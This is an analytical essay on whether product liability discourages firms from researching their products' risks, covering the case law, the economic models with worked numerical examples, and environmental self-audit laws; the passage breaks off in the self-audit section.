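# Does Liability Deter Firms from Investigating the Risks of Their Own Products?

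## The claim and the legal rules behind it

Product liability is the law under which companies compensate people injured by their products. It is also meant to give companies a reason to sell safer products. Scholars of law and economics have long disagreed about whether it gives companies a reason to study the dangers of their products or a reason to avoid studying them, and the same dispute has more recently arisen in AI policy.

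The dispute centres on an ordinary choice, such as whether a cosmetics company should approve its researchers' proposal for a two-year study of possible harm from its wrinkle cream. The company's lawyer sees that either side could use the study in court if a customer sues. The company could present it to the jury to show that it took care, while the customer's lawyer could use it to show that the cream causes the injury and that the company knew. If the company rejects the proposal, neither side will have the study as evidence.

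The chilling-effect claim is that fear of legal consequences leads a firm to investigate risks less than it otherwise would. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan 2026) defends a current version of this claim. According to the paper, makers of dangerous products often have reason not to test them, and once they find unfavorable evidence, they have reason not to weigh it carefully, disclose it or look further. On this account, lawsuits strengthen incentives that the market already creates.

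The rival claim is that the threat of lawsuits leads firms to investigate the risks of their products. A company that expects to pay for injuries wants to learn about them early, while it can still change or withdraw the product. Dana (2010), in *When Less Liability May Mean More Precaution*, treats this as a conventional view, held both by people who oppose mandatory testing as intrusive and by people who want tough testing laws.

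Both claims compare what a firm does with what it would have done if its legal exposure had been different. A firm that has never run a safety study may never have wanted one, even without the fear of lawsuits. A firm with a large safety laboratory may still have dropped the one study its lawyers feared. The comparison also depends on the alternative chosen, because the same firm could respond differently to abolishing liability, capping punitive damages, or shielding research files from plaintiffs.

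### Investigation, recording and disclosure

Liability may discourage firms from studying a risk, writing down the findings, or telling outsiders about them. People arguing about this chilling effect often fail to keep the three acts separate.

Suppose the cosmetics company runs its study, and the lawyer asks the researchers to present the results aloud and circulate no slides. The company has investigated without recording. If it instead files a full report and publishes nothing, it has investigated and recorded but not disclosed. Leaked internal research, such as Meta's on teenage Instagram users, is evidence that the firm investigated, and it may reveal a failure to disclose. People often cite such leaks, mistakenly, as a sign that liability stops firms from looking. Similarly, a company that publishes fewer papers than it used to may be doing less research or just publishing less of it.

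These acts affect one another. Researchers can't run a two-year clinical study without written records, so a ban on written findings will eventually stop most serious research. Outsiders can't distinguish an unrecorded investigation from no investigation, which makes investigation the hardest of these acts to measure.

### What a firm has to pay for

Shavell (2008) sets out the two basic liability rules in *Liability for Accidents*. Under strict liability, whoever causes an accident pays for the harm, however careful they were. Under negligence, they pay only if they took less care than the standard a court sets. Negligence is the dominant rule, and courts apply strict liability mainly to especially dangerous activities such as using explosives.

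Product liability is confusing because American courts call much of it "strict" while asking questions that belong to negligence. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp.* (1991), an asbestos case, the California Supreme Court observed that the state's courts had always required a firm to have actual or constructive knowledge of a danger before holding it strictly liable for failing to warn of it. Constructive knowledge is what courts treat a firm as knowing because reasonable investigation would have revealed it. The New Jersey Supreme Court used the same idea in *Feldman v. Lederle*, a suit by a woman whose teeth had turned grey from a tetracycline drug. Justice Schreiber wrote that drug makers must warn of dangers they know of, or should have known of from knowledge they could reasonably obtain.

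Dana places the possible rules on a spectrum. At one end, a firm is liable only for dangers it actually knew about, so it can avoid liability by never investigating. Dana doubts that any court has fully adopted that rule for products. At the other end is hindsight liability, under which a firm is liable for any harm the evidence at trial can prove, even harm no one could have foreseen when the product went on sale. Most American courts fall between the two and hold firms liable for dangers they "should have known" about, a standard vague enough for both sides to dispute in almost any case.

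### Rules that penalise knowledge

Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant internal documents, including emails and drafts. Privilege lets a company withhold confidential legal advice, but the company usually cannot make a safety study privileged by copying it to a lawyer. A private finding can therefore become a public exhibit. Discovery can also reveal that a company never tested its product. According to the engineering guide *Product Testing*, the question of whether the manufacturer ever tested the product typically first comes up in interrogatories, the written questions that one side sends the other.

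A firm's internal documents can affect how much it owes in damages. Courts can award punitive damages on top of the ordinary damages that compensate the victim. The modern standard for punitive damages, as Ramakrishnan describes it, includes conscious disregard of a known and substantial risk. A report that executives read before they continued selling the product is close to ideal proof of such disregard. A firm that refuses to investigate can also face punitive damages for reckless indifference to other people's rights, but indifference is harder to prove than disregard documented in a memo.

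Economists have a different reason for making some defendants pay more than the harm they did. Shavell explains that when injurers often escape liability, higher damages in the cases that succeed can make up for it. If an injurer pays for only one accident in four, damages of four times the harm give it the right incentive. This reasoning fits poorly with a test based on what the firm knew, because the maker of an untested product with slow, obscure effects is among the most likely to escape liability and also among the hardest to hold liable for conscious disregard.

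The rule that most penalizes a firm for learning about its product's risks may be the ordinary requirement that the plaintiff prove causation. Lin (2010), in *Deciphering the Chemical Soup*, divides this requirement into general causation, that the substance can cause this kind of injury, and specific causation, that it caused the plaintiff's injury. Proving causation for a disease with many causes takes scientific studies. Geistfeld (2001), in *Scientific Uncertainty and Causation in Tort Law*, reports that a growing number of courts have insisted on studies of human populations in which exposure at least doubled the risk.

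The doubling comes from the civil standard of proof, "more likely than not". Suppose a disease develops in 10 of every 100,000 unexposed people and 25 of every 100,000 people who use the cream. On the simplest reading, the cream accounts for 15 of those 25 cases, or 60 per cent, so any one user's illness is probably due to it. If the second figure were 18, the cream would account for 8 of the 18 cases, which is less than half, and each user's claim would fail.

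Studies of that size are slow and expensive, and the manufacturer is often the only party able to run them. If it does no research, usually nobody else does, and the plaintiff has no case. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, calls this "immunity for ignorance". A manufacturer that does the research and finds a risk supplies the missing half of the plaintiff's evidence.

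The strength of this argument depends on the probability of attribution, the chance that a harm will be traced to the product and proved in court. Someone who loses a finger to a power saw can prove the cause without epidemiological evidence. Asbestos has a signature disease, asbestosis, which nothing else causes. At the other extreme, Dana gives the example of a skin cream containing nanoparticles. Few users know which creams contain them, almost nobody keeps a record of old cosmetics, and an illness might appear decades later, when diet, genes or smoking could also explain it. Wagner accepts this limit and applies the claim of immunity mainly to latent harms with no signature disease.

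Geistfeld points out that a plaintiff can still sue over the warning, alleging that the label should have disclosed that the product *might* cause cancer. She needs a reasonable scientific basis for suspicion, such as proof that an ingredient causes cancer in animals, and she can get it from research by someone other than the manufacturer. Whether the product caused her own cancer then mostly affects the amount of damages. So early, inconclusive findings can create liability, and a manufacturer cannot always prevent such findings by doing no research of its own.

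### Rules that penalise ignorance

However, one legal rule should, in principle, remove the advantage of not looking. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law that US judges often follow, makes a seller responsible for reasonable testing before it markets a product. Courts then charge the seller "with knowledge of what reasonable testing would reveal". If inadequate or absent testing results in a defect that causes harm, the seller is liable. Lin cites many decisions that take a similar approach. In one from 1990, a federal appeals court treated an asbestos maker as knowing what it would have learned from its own tests or from others in the industry who were testing. *Avoiding product liability claims* describes the prevailing approach to reasonable testing as a sliding scale, on which more dangerous products require more testing.

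The cosmetics company should therefore gain nothing by rejecting its researchers' proposal, because a court will treat it as if it had approved the research and read the results. But a plaintiff has to prove what study a reasonable company would have run at the time and what it would have found. Mark Geistfeld, in a 2006 treatise that Dana quotes, objected that this is "extraordinarily demanding" to prove, so the rule "effectively immunizes" manufacturers even from liability for many risks they could have discovered. The most convincing proof would be such a study, but a plaintiff who had one would not have lacked evidence on causation in the first place.

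A plaintiff also cannot sue a manufacturer solely for failing to test its product. Bexis (2010), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device makers, tried to compile every decision that rejects a separate duty to test, starting with a 1972 Iowa case about a rope sling. Because the list includes only decisions that reject the duty, it cannot show how most courts rule. But Lin, who wants manufacturers to test more, reads the law the same way. In Lin's account, courts recognise a duty to test, but a plaintiff can enforce it only after an injury, as part of a claim about a defect or a warning. In 1998, the Massachusetts high court held that a failure to test is relevant evidence of a defect but not a separate basis for liability.

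Testing also helps a defendant directly, as proof of care. Some courts give a complete defence to a manufacturer whose research matched the state of the art, meaning everything that could have been known scientifically at the time. Wagner thinks companies cannot rely on this, because plaintiffs typically choose where to sue and can avoid states that allow the defence, and a jury may decide that a good research programme fell slightly short. Still, defendants plainly value testing as evidence of care. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, the plaintiffs allege that the company compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI answers that it tested the model thoroughly before release, including for effects on users' mental health. Ramakrishnan, who cites both filings, found the same kind of defence in every comparable case. A thin testing record would hurt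 the company here, which is consistent with the rival claim.

Under strict liability, a firm pays regardless of what it knew, but Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan disagree about whether this encourages research. Geistfeld, relying on Shavell's economic work, says that strict liability for unknown risks gives firms the best incentive to do research, though tort law generally covers only foreseeable risks. Ramakrishnan expects the opposite where causation is in doubt. The firm can no longer defend itself by using test records to prove care, but the plaintiff can still use them to prove causation, and evidence of guilt can still lead to punitive damages. Wagner attributes the disagreement to the assumption, made in the argument that strict liability encourages research, that plaintiffs can prove their case without the manufacturer's research. That assumption holds for the saw but probably not for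 the cream.

### Other reasons not to look

A firm with no fear of lawsuits could still decide not to study its product's risks. According to Wagner's figures, one test for whether a chemical causes cancer cost $2–4 million in the mid-1990s, and competitors selling the same chemical would share the benefit of a favorable result without paying for it. That benefit is limited because, as Lin notes, no study can establish that a substance carries no risk. An unfavorable result brings bad publicity and lost sales, while untested competing products appear harmless.

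Regulation can also discourage testing. Under the US chemicals statute as it stood in 2010, a company introducing a new chemical had to give the Environmental Protection Agency any health data it held but did not have to produce any. Some neglect of testing is unintentional. A 1983 study of nine companies by George Eads and Peter Reuter, which Wagner summarises, found design work so divided between departments that company officials could wrongly assume someone else had done the safety testing. Despite the concern about lawsuits, Ramakrishnan attributes firms' reluctance to investigate "to a significant extent" to market pressure.

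### What would isolate the effect of liability

All of these reasons have the same observable result, which is that no study exists. To isolate the effect of liability, a researcher needs a change or difference in legal exposure, such as a new statute, a court ruling or a border between two states with different rules. The researcher also needs a measure of investigation itself, such as tests run or audits completed, because counts of published findings mix investigation with disclosure. Finally, the researcher needs a comparison group of similar firms whose exposure stayed the same, because budgets, scandals and new instruments also affect the amount of safety research.

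If one state shielded safety studies from discovery, and firms there began to run more of them while firms in a neighboring state did not, the shield would be the likely cause. In practice, a company that sells nationwide can be sued in either state, so its lawyers may give similar advice wherever it is based.

Weaker evidence is still useful. A memo in which a lawyer advises against a study shows liability discouraging research at one firm. It doesn't show how often this happens, or how often lawyers at other firms ask for a study because they fear having none to show. Evidence about beliefs is less direct. Dana quotes Wagner's observation that manufacturers appear to think research into latent harms invites lawsuits. Managers act on their beliefs, but evidence that they hold this one doesn't show that any firm cancelled a study because of it.

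The best-known figures for chemicals do not meet this standard. Wagner reports that no toxicity research was available for more than 80 per cent of the chemicals in commerce, and takes this to confirm that manufacturers choose ignorance. The figure covers only research that outsiders could find, and it has no comparison group. A 1984 National Research Council survey, which Wagner also cites, does compare groups. It found enough data for at least a partial assessment of health hazards for 94 per cent of pesticides and 92 per cent of drugs, against about 10 per cent of unregulated chemicals. But makers of all these products could face lawsuits, and the difference between the groups is that regulators demanded tests for pesticides and drugs. Wagner notes in a footnote that, as of 1997, nobody appeared to have tried to determine how liability rules affect testing for latent harms, either with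 data or through a systematic reading of the cases.

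## Economic models of when a firm prefers not to know, 1985–2012

Economists had been modeling how liability affects testing for more than a decade when Wagner looked for data on the question and found none. Their models can show when avoiding research is cheaper for a firm, though not how often firms avoid it. In most of these models, a firm does not know whether its product is harmful and can pay for a study that would determine whether it is. The firm compares its expected costs with and without the study.

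### Free tests and a duty to disclose

In *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1984), Matthews and Postlewaite examined how a duty to publish test results affects a seller's willingness to test. Their model, published in a journal in 1985, does not include lawsuits. The seller can test its product for free, and buyers cannot see whether it has.

Suppose a seller will earn $10 million if buyers know its product is safe and $2 million if they know it is harmful, and the two are equally likely. If buyers believe nobody has tested the product, they treat it as average and the seller earns $7 million. Testing it and publishing the result would earn $6 million on average, so the seller prefers not to test. A law that makes sellers publish any results they have helps this seller, because buyers will then take its silence to mean that it has not tested the product.

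Without the law, the seller has more reason to test. It could test in secret, publish a good result and earn $10 million, or hide a bad one and still earn $7 million. Buyers can work this out, so they begin to treat silence as a sign of a bad result. Sellers that publish nothing then earn less, which gives those with middling results a reason to publish, and eventually only the worst results stay hidden. Sanford Grossman described this process, which economists call unraveling, in 1981. The seller ends up testing and disclosing, although it would have earned more if it could have proved that it had not tested.

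A disclosure law can reduce testing because it makes a firm's claim of ignorance believable. The argument assumes that testing is free and that buyers know this, conditions far from those of a two-year clinical study.

### What a court expects the firm to have known

*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell 1992) shifted the focus from buyers to courts. In its model, an uninsured firm can pay to learn how risky its activity is before choosing how much to spend on care, and it cares only about its average cost. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle 2014) restates Shavell's rules one by one, and a small example shows how the rules differ.

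Suppose a product has a one in five chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, it will do $100 million of harm, and a $30 million redesign would cut that to $20 million. A $2 million study would reveal whether the redesign is needed. Without the study, the redesign isn't worth $30 million, because it would prevent only $16 million of harm on average.

| Rule | Expected cost without the study | Expected cost with the study | What the firm does |
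|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $20 million | $12 million | Studies |
| Negligence, judged by what the firm knew | $0 | $8 million | Does not study |
| Negligence, judged by what it should have learned | $20 million | $8 million | Studies |

Under strict liability, the ignorant firm expects to pay $20 million, because it faces a one-in-five chance of paying $100 million. The informed firm pays $2 million for the study and, one time in five, $30 million for the redesign and $20 million for the remaining harm, for an expected total of $12 million. These are also the costs to society, so the firm does the study exactly when doing so lowers society's expected costs, which is Shavell's favorable result for strict liability.

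If courts judge care by actual knowledge, the ignorant firm owes nothing, because it was reasonable not to redesign on a vague suspicion. Doing the study would only oblige the firm to spend money. If courts instead use constructive knowledge, the ignorant firm pays the full $20 million, while a firm that studies the risk and redesigns has taken due care and owes no damages.

Shavell found that the results under negligence depend on how courts define the duty to learn. Courts could treat a failure to become informed as negligence in itself, however careful the firm was otherwise, or they could ask how careful the firm would have been after doing whatever research was worth its cost. Under a stricter version, courts assume that the firm should always have learned the truth, even where learning it was a waste of money, and this can produce too much research. If the study cost $12 million, society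 would be better off without it, because total costs would be $22 million with the study and $20 million without it. A firm facing this stricter version would still run the study, because it would pay only $18 million and would not have to pay for the harm that remains after the redesign.

Insurance complicates the favorable result. Bajtelsmit and Thistle replace Shavell's firm with one that dislikes risk and can buy full cover at a fair price. Under strict liability, the ignorant firm in the example can pay a $20 million premium and know its costs for certain. If it does the study first, it will pay $2 million if the news is good. If the news is bad, it will pay $52 million, including the redesign and a premium for the remaining harm. The average is still $12 million, but a cautious owner might prefer the certain $20 million. Bajtelsmit and Thistle call this gamble classification risk, and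 show that it can make ignorance the better choice, but only when insurance is available. They also show that insurers can remove the problem by charging every firm the same premium and giving a rebate to those that become informed and pay for the extra care. The effect probably matters less for a large company whose shareholders spread their risks than for a small one.

### When looking raises the chance of punishment

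In Shavell's model, the firm pays for the harm it does whether or not it has investigated. Jennifer Arlen dropped that assumption in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). The paper covers crimes by employees, for which US law can punish the company even if its managers tried to prevent them. A company that polices its staff deters some offences but also uncovers others, and evidence of those can reach prosecutors.

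Suppose employees would commit ten offences a year if the company did nothing, and the government would detect two. An internal policing programme would reduce the offences to six, but evidence from the company's investigators would lead the government to detect three. If the fine is $10 million per detected offence, the programme raises the company's expected fines from $20 million to $30 million while preventing four offences. Doubling the fine gives the company a stronger incentive not to police itself, because the programme then adds $20 million to its expected fines instead of $10 million.

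Whether policing raises or lowers a company's fines depends on the numbers assumed. If the government would have detected five of the original ten offences anyway, policing would cut the company's fines, and a larger fine would encourage more of it. Arlen considered several ways to remove the conflict, including lower fines for companies that police themselves and a rule that keeps their findings out of evidence. In the original example, a programme would stop adding to a company's fines only if the fine for companies with programmes were below about $6.7 million an offence.

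### Hindsight and recalls

In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville*, a 1982 asbestos case, the New Jersey Supreme Court adopted a rule close to hindsight liability, the strictest rule on Dana's spectrum. The court predicted that manufacturers would "invest more actively in safety research". Ben-Shahar's *Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?* (1998) examines the incentives hindsight liability creates for a manufacturer designing a product whose dangers are still uncertain.

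When courts judge a product with hindsight, a manufacturer that considers its design reasonable on the available science may still lose once later evidence arrives. Ignorance is no longer a defence, which removes one reason not to study the product. But careful research is no longer a secure defence either, since the manufacturer can do little about a defect that nobody could have anticipated, and its liability becomes strict in practice. Ben-Shahar found that hindsight distorts the choices a manufacturer makes before launch, so it does not simply bring the extra research that the court expected.

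*How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products* (Ben-Shahar, 2005) models a manufacturer that receives an early hint that a product already on sale is dangerous. The manufacturer can pay for a study that would settle the question, recall the product at once, or keep selling it. If courts and customers know as much as the manufacturer does, strict liability works as Shavell said. The manufacturer will pay for injuries from past sales regardless of what it does next, so those injuries do not affect its choice.

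Ben-Shahar then assumes that the injury can also have other causes, as a heart attack can, and that a recall acts as a public confession. Before a recall, only some injured customers can win in court. After it, all of them sue and win, including some whose injuries the product did not cause.

Suppose the product has an even chance of being harmful. If it is, $200 million of injuries of the relevant kind will occur among past customers and another $200 million among future ones, and the product causes 80 per cent of each. The product should come off the market, because the expected harm to future customers is $80 million and future sales are worth only $70 million. But the manufacturer keeps selling it, because it expects to lose $100 million if it recalls the product and only $90 million, net of future sales, if it doesn't.

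The manufacturer in this example would still pay for research, but not enough. A study that settled the question would be worth $25 million to it and $35 million to society. If past sales were three times future sales, the study would be worth nothing to the manufacturer, because even proof of harm would not persuade it to recall the product. A recall would prompt too many claims from past customers.

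The California Supreme Court had assumed that the longer a product has been on the market, the more incentive its manufacturer has to act, because its exposure to liability grows. The legal scholar James Henderson argued in 1983 that manufacturers would instead become more reluctant to act, because plaintiffs could use an improvement against them in claims over older designs. Ben-Shahar's model supports Henderson as long as a recall increases the share of past customers who can win their claims.

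The assumption that recalls bring lawsuits has some support. Ben-Shahar reports that nobody had sued Bayer over its cholesterol drug Baycol before the company withdrew it in 2001, although the label already carried a warning. Within a year there were close to 15,000 suits. Rule 407 of US evidence law is a partial remedy, since it stops plaintiffs from using safety measures taken after an injury as proof that the product was defective. It cannot stop news of a recall from alerting customers and their lawyers.

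### Disclosure duties when research is expensive

A recall is a voluntary announcement. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (in print 2012), returned to laws that require firms to disclose product risks. They replaced the free test in Matthews and Postlewaite's model with one that costs some firms more than others. Buyers in their model cannot see a firm's testing cost or tell whether a firm that discloses nothing has tested.

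Buyers therefore can't tell whether a silent firm is hiding bad news or found the research too expensive. They become somewhat suspicious, but unraveling stops partway and bad news can stay hidden.

Suppose again that a firm earns $10 million if buyers know its product is safe and $2 million if they know it is harmful, but that an untested product now earns $5 million. If firms must disclose their results, research raises average earnings from $5 million to $6 million, so a firm will pay up to $1 million for it. If firms may stay silent, suppose a silent firm earns $4 million because buyers are suspicious. A firm that does research then earns $10 million after good news and $4 million after bad news. That averages $7 million, compared with $4 million without research, so the firm will pay up to $3 million for it. The firm will therefore do a study that costs $2 million only if it may hide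 the result.

A disclosure duty thus tells buyers more of what firms already know but weakens firms' incentive to do research. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either regime can be better for society. Allowing silence is better when the additional good news that reaches buyers outweighs the bad news that firms hide, after counting the cost of the research. Mandatory disclosure would be better if the government could also require the right research, but regulators usually know too little to do this well. For example, US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one.

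Shavell had been more favorable to disclosure laws in an earlier paper, *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), which concluded that voluntary disclosure leads to too much spending on information and that sellers should have to disclose it. In the later model, sellers usually capture only part of the benefit that research brings to consumers, so they may do too little of it. Being free to hide bad news can encourage them to do more.

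Polinsky and Shavell also add liability to their model. A negligence rule changes little, because a firm that takes proper care pays nothing and consumers still bear the remaining risk. Under strict liability, the disclosure duty has no effect. Consumers are fully compensated for any injury, so they do not need to know the risk, and the firm includes its expected payments in the price. This result holds only if injured consumers know whom to sue and can win.

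A firm may also respond by running a less informative test. *Test Design*, a later economics paper, models sellers who choose what their tests reveal and predicts that simple pass/fail certification will tend to dominate. A firm can satisfy its customers with a pass/fail test without learning how large a risk is.

### Testing a product already on sale

Dana's model most directly represents the cosmetics company's decision. The company is about to launch a wrinkle cream containing nanoparticles and can begin a long-term study at the same time. Results would arrive partway through the cream's expected life on the market. If they show harm, the company withdraws the cream and faces claims from the customers exposed so far. If it does no study, it sells the cream for its full expected life and pays only if independent research later links the cream to injuries, which Dana assumes cannot happen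 before that period ends.

Dana gives an extreme case in which a study costs almost nothing and is certain to reveal that a product causes harm. If the company runs the study and withdraws the product, it faces $3 million of liability. If it skips the study and sells the product for its full run, the liability is $400 million, but there is only a 0.7 per cent chance that anyone outside the company ever connects the harm to the product, so the expected liability is $2.8 million. The company therefore saves an expected $200,000 by skipping a study that would have prevented almost all the harm.

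In a less extreme example, the chance that the cream is harmful is 0.2 and the study costs $5 million. If the cream is harmful, damages will be $100 million if the company withdraws it after the study and $300 million over the full run. Once someone proves the harm, there is a 0.5 chance that a court will hold the company liable, as there might be if the outcome under a "should have known" standard is uncertain. P is the probability of attribution without the company's own research. We assume for now that the study never misses a harm and that its findings prove causation.

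- Testing costs 5 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = $15 million.
- Not testing costs 0.2 × P × 0.5 × 300 = $30 million × P.

Testing costs the company less than not testing only if P, the chance that outsiders will trace the harm, is greater than 0.5. If the company believes that P is 0.3, it expects not testing to cost $9 million and will not run the study. The study would still be worthwhile for society, because withdrawing a harmful cream early prevents $200 million of injuries, or $40 million on average after allowing for the chance that the cream is harmless.

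Strict liability raises the company's chance of losing from 0.5 to 1. Testing then costs $25 million and not testing costs $60 million × P, so the threshold falls to about 0.42. Strict liability encourages testing, but less than might be expected, because it also doubles what the company pays for injuries its own study reveals.

The threshold has two parts. The first is the ratio of damages after an early withdrawal to damages over the full run, here 100 to 300, or about 0.33. The second is the cost of the study relative to the liability at stake, which adds about 0.17 in the first version and 0.08 under strict liability. Larger damages or a cheaper study can reduce only the second part. Even if the study were free, a company that estimated P at less than one third would lose money by running it.

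These thresholds do not by themselves show a chilling effect. Without liability, this company would have no reason to spend $5 million on a study, so liability could only increase its research. Liability can deter a study only if the company had another reason to run it. Suppose the study is also worth $8 million in customer trust and better future products. Without liability, the company runs it and gains $3 million. With liability and a 0.5 chance of losing, the study's net cost is $7 million, and the company runs it only if P is above about 0.23. If P is 0.1, liability stops a study the company would otherwise have run.

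Dana measures the deterrent against a different alternative, in which the company remains liable for harm it failed to discover but not for harm that its own study reveals. In the original example, without the $8 million benefit, the company would then weigh a $5 million study against an expected bill of $30 million × P, and would test whenever P exceeded one sixth. When P is between one sixth and one half, liability for its own discoveries stops the research. Whether liability encourages or deters research by the same company therefore depends on which legal change is being considered.

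### Changing the assumptions

The example so far leaves out the profit the company loses when it withdraws the cream. If withdrawal sacrifices $50 million of profit, the expected cost of testing rises by $10 million to $25 million, so the company tests only if P exceeds about 0.83. At $75 million of lost profit, the company would not test even if it were certain that someone else would trace the harm. Ben-Shahar warns against treating all such losses as greed, because the profit partly reflects what customers would lose if the product disappeared. But the company also avoids the study when the cream would harm customers more than it benefits them.

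The study may also miss a harm. If it detects only 80 per cent of harmful products, the company may pay for the study and still face claims for the full run. This raises the threshold in the original example slightly, to about 0.54.

A heavier penalty for failing to test, by contrast, encourages testing. Suppose courts apply strict liability to companies that never tested and keep the 0.5 chance of losing for those that did. Testing still costs $15 million, but not testing now costs $60 million × P, so the threshold falls to 0.25. Dana thinks such a change is unrealistic because state courts have no tradition of applying a stricter standard when outsiders discover the harm. A federal law requiring them to do so would also raise objections about fairness and investment.

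The penalty would have little effect on the most obscure risks. If P is 0.01, not testing costs $300,000 under the original standard, and a court would have to multiply damages by 50 to make the two choices equally expensive. A fixed fine for not testing would work better, because a regulator can impose it without proving that the product hurt anyone. In the example, any fine above $15 million would make testing the cheaper choice, even if P were zero.

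Punitive damages affect a company that learns of a risk and wants to keep selling. Suppose withdrawing the harmful cream would cost $150 million in lost profit and that, if the company hides the study in its files, there is a 0.5 chance that someone else traces the harm. Assume also that the company is certain to lose once the harm is traced, because it has actual knowledge of the risk. Continuing to sell would cost an expected $150 million in damages. Withdrawing would cost $200 million, the lost profit plus an expected $50 million in damages, so the company keeps the cream on the market.

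If the law adds $200 million of punitive damages for knowingly leaving the risk in place, the expected cost of continuing to sell the product rises to $250 million. A company that knows of the risk now withdraws the product, as the law intends. But before the company does any research, its expected cost of testing also rises, from $35 million to $45 million, while the cost of not testing is still $15 million. The punitive damages that make a company act on a known risk therefore also give it another reason not to test.

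A company that always withdraws dangerous products promptly should have nothing to fear from punitive damages if courts get the facts right. Ben-Shahar doubts they can, because they would have to establish what the manufacturer knew, when it knew it, and how serious the risk looked at the time. If a company in the original example faced even a one in four chance of $200 million in punitive damages after a prompt withdrawal, testing would cost $25 million instead of $15 million. Such mistakes could also push manufacturers toward hasty recalls.

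### Why the strict liability result depends on tracing

Shavell's strict liability result holds because ignorance does not reduce the damages a firm pays for harm. In the redesign example, an ignorant firm expected to pay $20 million and an informed one $12 million. If victims could trace only one injury in ten, the ignorant firm would expect to pay $2 million. The study would then have no value to the firm, because even if it knew its product was dangerous, it would rather pay $10 million in expected damages than $30 million for the redesign.

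A low chance that harm will be traced to the firm does not by itself make knowledge harmful to the firm. If the chance is one in ten whether or not the firm investigates, the firm will not pay for the study, but it has no reason to refuse the same information for free. Shavell's remedy of multiplying damages to make up for injurers who escape liability would also work here, because damages ten times as high would make the firm face the full cost of the harm again.

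A firm has a reason not to investigate when doing so makes harm more likely to be traced to its product. The firm's files may supply the missing proof of causation, or its withdrawal of the product may alert everyone who used it. The firm then faces full liability if it investigates and only a fraction of it if it does not. Multiplying damages in every successful case would not solve this, because it would also increase what the firm pays if it investigates. The multiplier would have to apply only when outsiders found the harm, and Ben-Shahar points out that courts would struggle to identify those cases or calculate the right multiple.

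Shavell's result therefore holds for the saw but probably not for the cream. Wagner's argument about toxic chemicals and Ramakrishnan's about AI both depend on this difference.

### Liability relief in return for testing

Dana proposes reducing what a company pays for harm that its testing reveals. In the original example, full relief lowers the cost of testing from $15 million to $5 million, the price of the study, and lowers the threshold for P from one half to one sixth. Relief from half the damages would lower the threshold to one third.

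One objection to relief is that injured people would lose compensation, but customers can still be better off as a group. Suppose P is 0.3. Without relief, the company does no study, and customers suffer an expected $60 million of harm and receive $9 million, leaving $51 million uncompensated. With full relief, it does the study and withdraws a harmful cream early, so customers suffer $20 million of harm and receive nothing. Dana acknowledges that this is little comfort to someone the cream has already injured, who may have no way of knowing whether the harm would have come to light without the relief.

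Dana therefore prefers, at least in part, a policy that subsidises liability insurance for companies that test and requires every maker of nanotechnology products to carry it. Victims could still collect compensation, but the government would bear some of the cost, and Dana warns that industries have a history of capturing public insurance programmes.

If the relief covered only harm discovered after launch, some companies would skip testing before launch and rely on the cheaper protection available later, after customers had been exposed. Dana would therefore require testing both before and after launch. Requiring both costs companies more, so some that would have accepted the simpler offer will continue to do neither.

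Relief would cover claims that a company failed to test or monitor adequately, but it would not protect a company that knew of a danger and failed to act on it, or one that misled regulators. A federal statute would set the terms, regulators would oversee the studies, and the public would have access to the important results. Dana's closest precedent is the federal law that shields makers of some approved medical devices from state lawsuits. Critics object that it shelters companies that already knew of a risk.

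Companies might also wait for competitors to test first. If two sunscreens contain the same particles, one company's study can reveal the danger in both, and the other company saves the cost of research. Relief available only to companies that test gives the second company a reason to test too. Published research also raises P for companies that still haven't tested, because it gives outsiders more evidence. Dana suggests offering the largest benefits to early participants for this reason.

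### When to expect a chill

The models predict that liability will discourage a company from studying a risk when it has its own reasons to do so, outsiders are unlikely to trace the harm, and the study would make successful claims much more likely. The effect grows when most potential victims have already used the product, because a discovery then leads to claims from them but prevents little further harm. It also grows when courts in practice judge the company by what it actually knew, or when they cannot distinguish a prompt response from conscious disregard.

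The models predict more research when the company will probably be held liable for the harm anyway and early knowledge would let it prevent most of the damage. The prediction is stronger if courts can establish what a reasonable study would have found, or if companies can be penalized for failing to test without proof of injury. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a duty to disclose weakens the incentive to test unless strict liability already guarantees consumers compensation.

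The same increase in liability can therefore have opposite effects on two companies. Suppose all the damages in the cream example double. One company puts P at 0.45 and has no other reason to test. Before the increase, it skips the study because testing would cost $15 million and not testing $13.5 million. After the increase, it runs the study because testing costs $25 million and not testing $27 million. A second company puts P at 0.25 and gets $8 million of other benefits from testing. Before the increase, it runs the study because testing has a net cost of $7 million and not testing costs $7.5 million. After the increase, it skips the study because those costs rise to $17 million and $15 million. A researcher who measured only the total number of studies would see no change.

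## Environmental self-audits, 1986–2011

By 2001, about half of US states had passed laws protecting companies that checked their own compliance with pollution rules. Similar factories therefore faced different legal exposure depending on their location, which was close to the comparison needed to test the chilling effect. Supporters of the laws predicted that companies would audit more once prosecutors and plaintiffs could not use the findings, while opponents predicted that the laws would mainly hide pollution.

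An environmental audit is a systematic review of whether a facility meets the environmental rules that apply to it. Occidental Petroleum, for example, had to monitor 140,000 points at its Texas facilities for leaks (Pfaff and Sanchirico, *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, 2004). No law required companies to audit themselves. Those that did had business reasons, according to *Environmental Auditing* (1995), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which reviewed government programmes for Congress. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recommended auditing in a 1986 policy statement. The agency declined to promise fewer inspections or lighter enforcement in return (Stafford, *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, 2007).

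### The complaint and the legal response

Companies complained that an audit could supply the evidence against them. Pfaff and Sanchirico write that an employee who learns of a violation might report it, a court might order loyal employees to testify, and the other side in a lawsuit might obtain the audit files. Arlen's model of self-policing is based on the same assumption. In several well-publicized cases, including one involving Coors in Colorado, companies discovered that a practice they had thought harmless was causing illegal emissions, told the regulators, and received significant fines.

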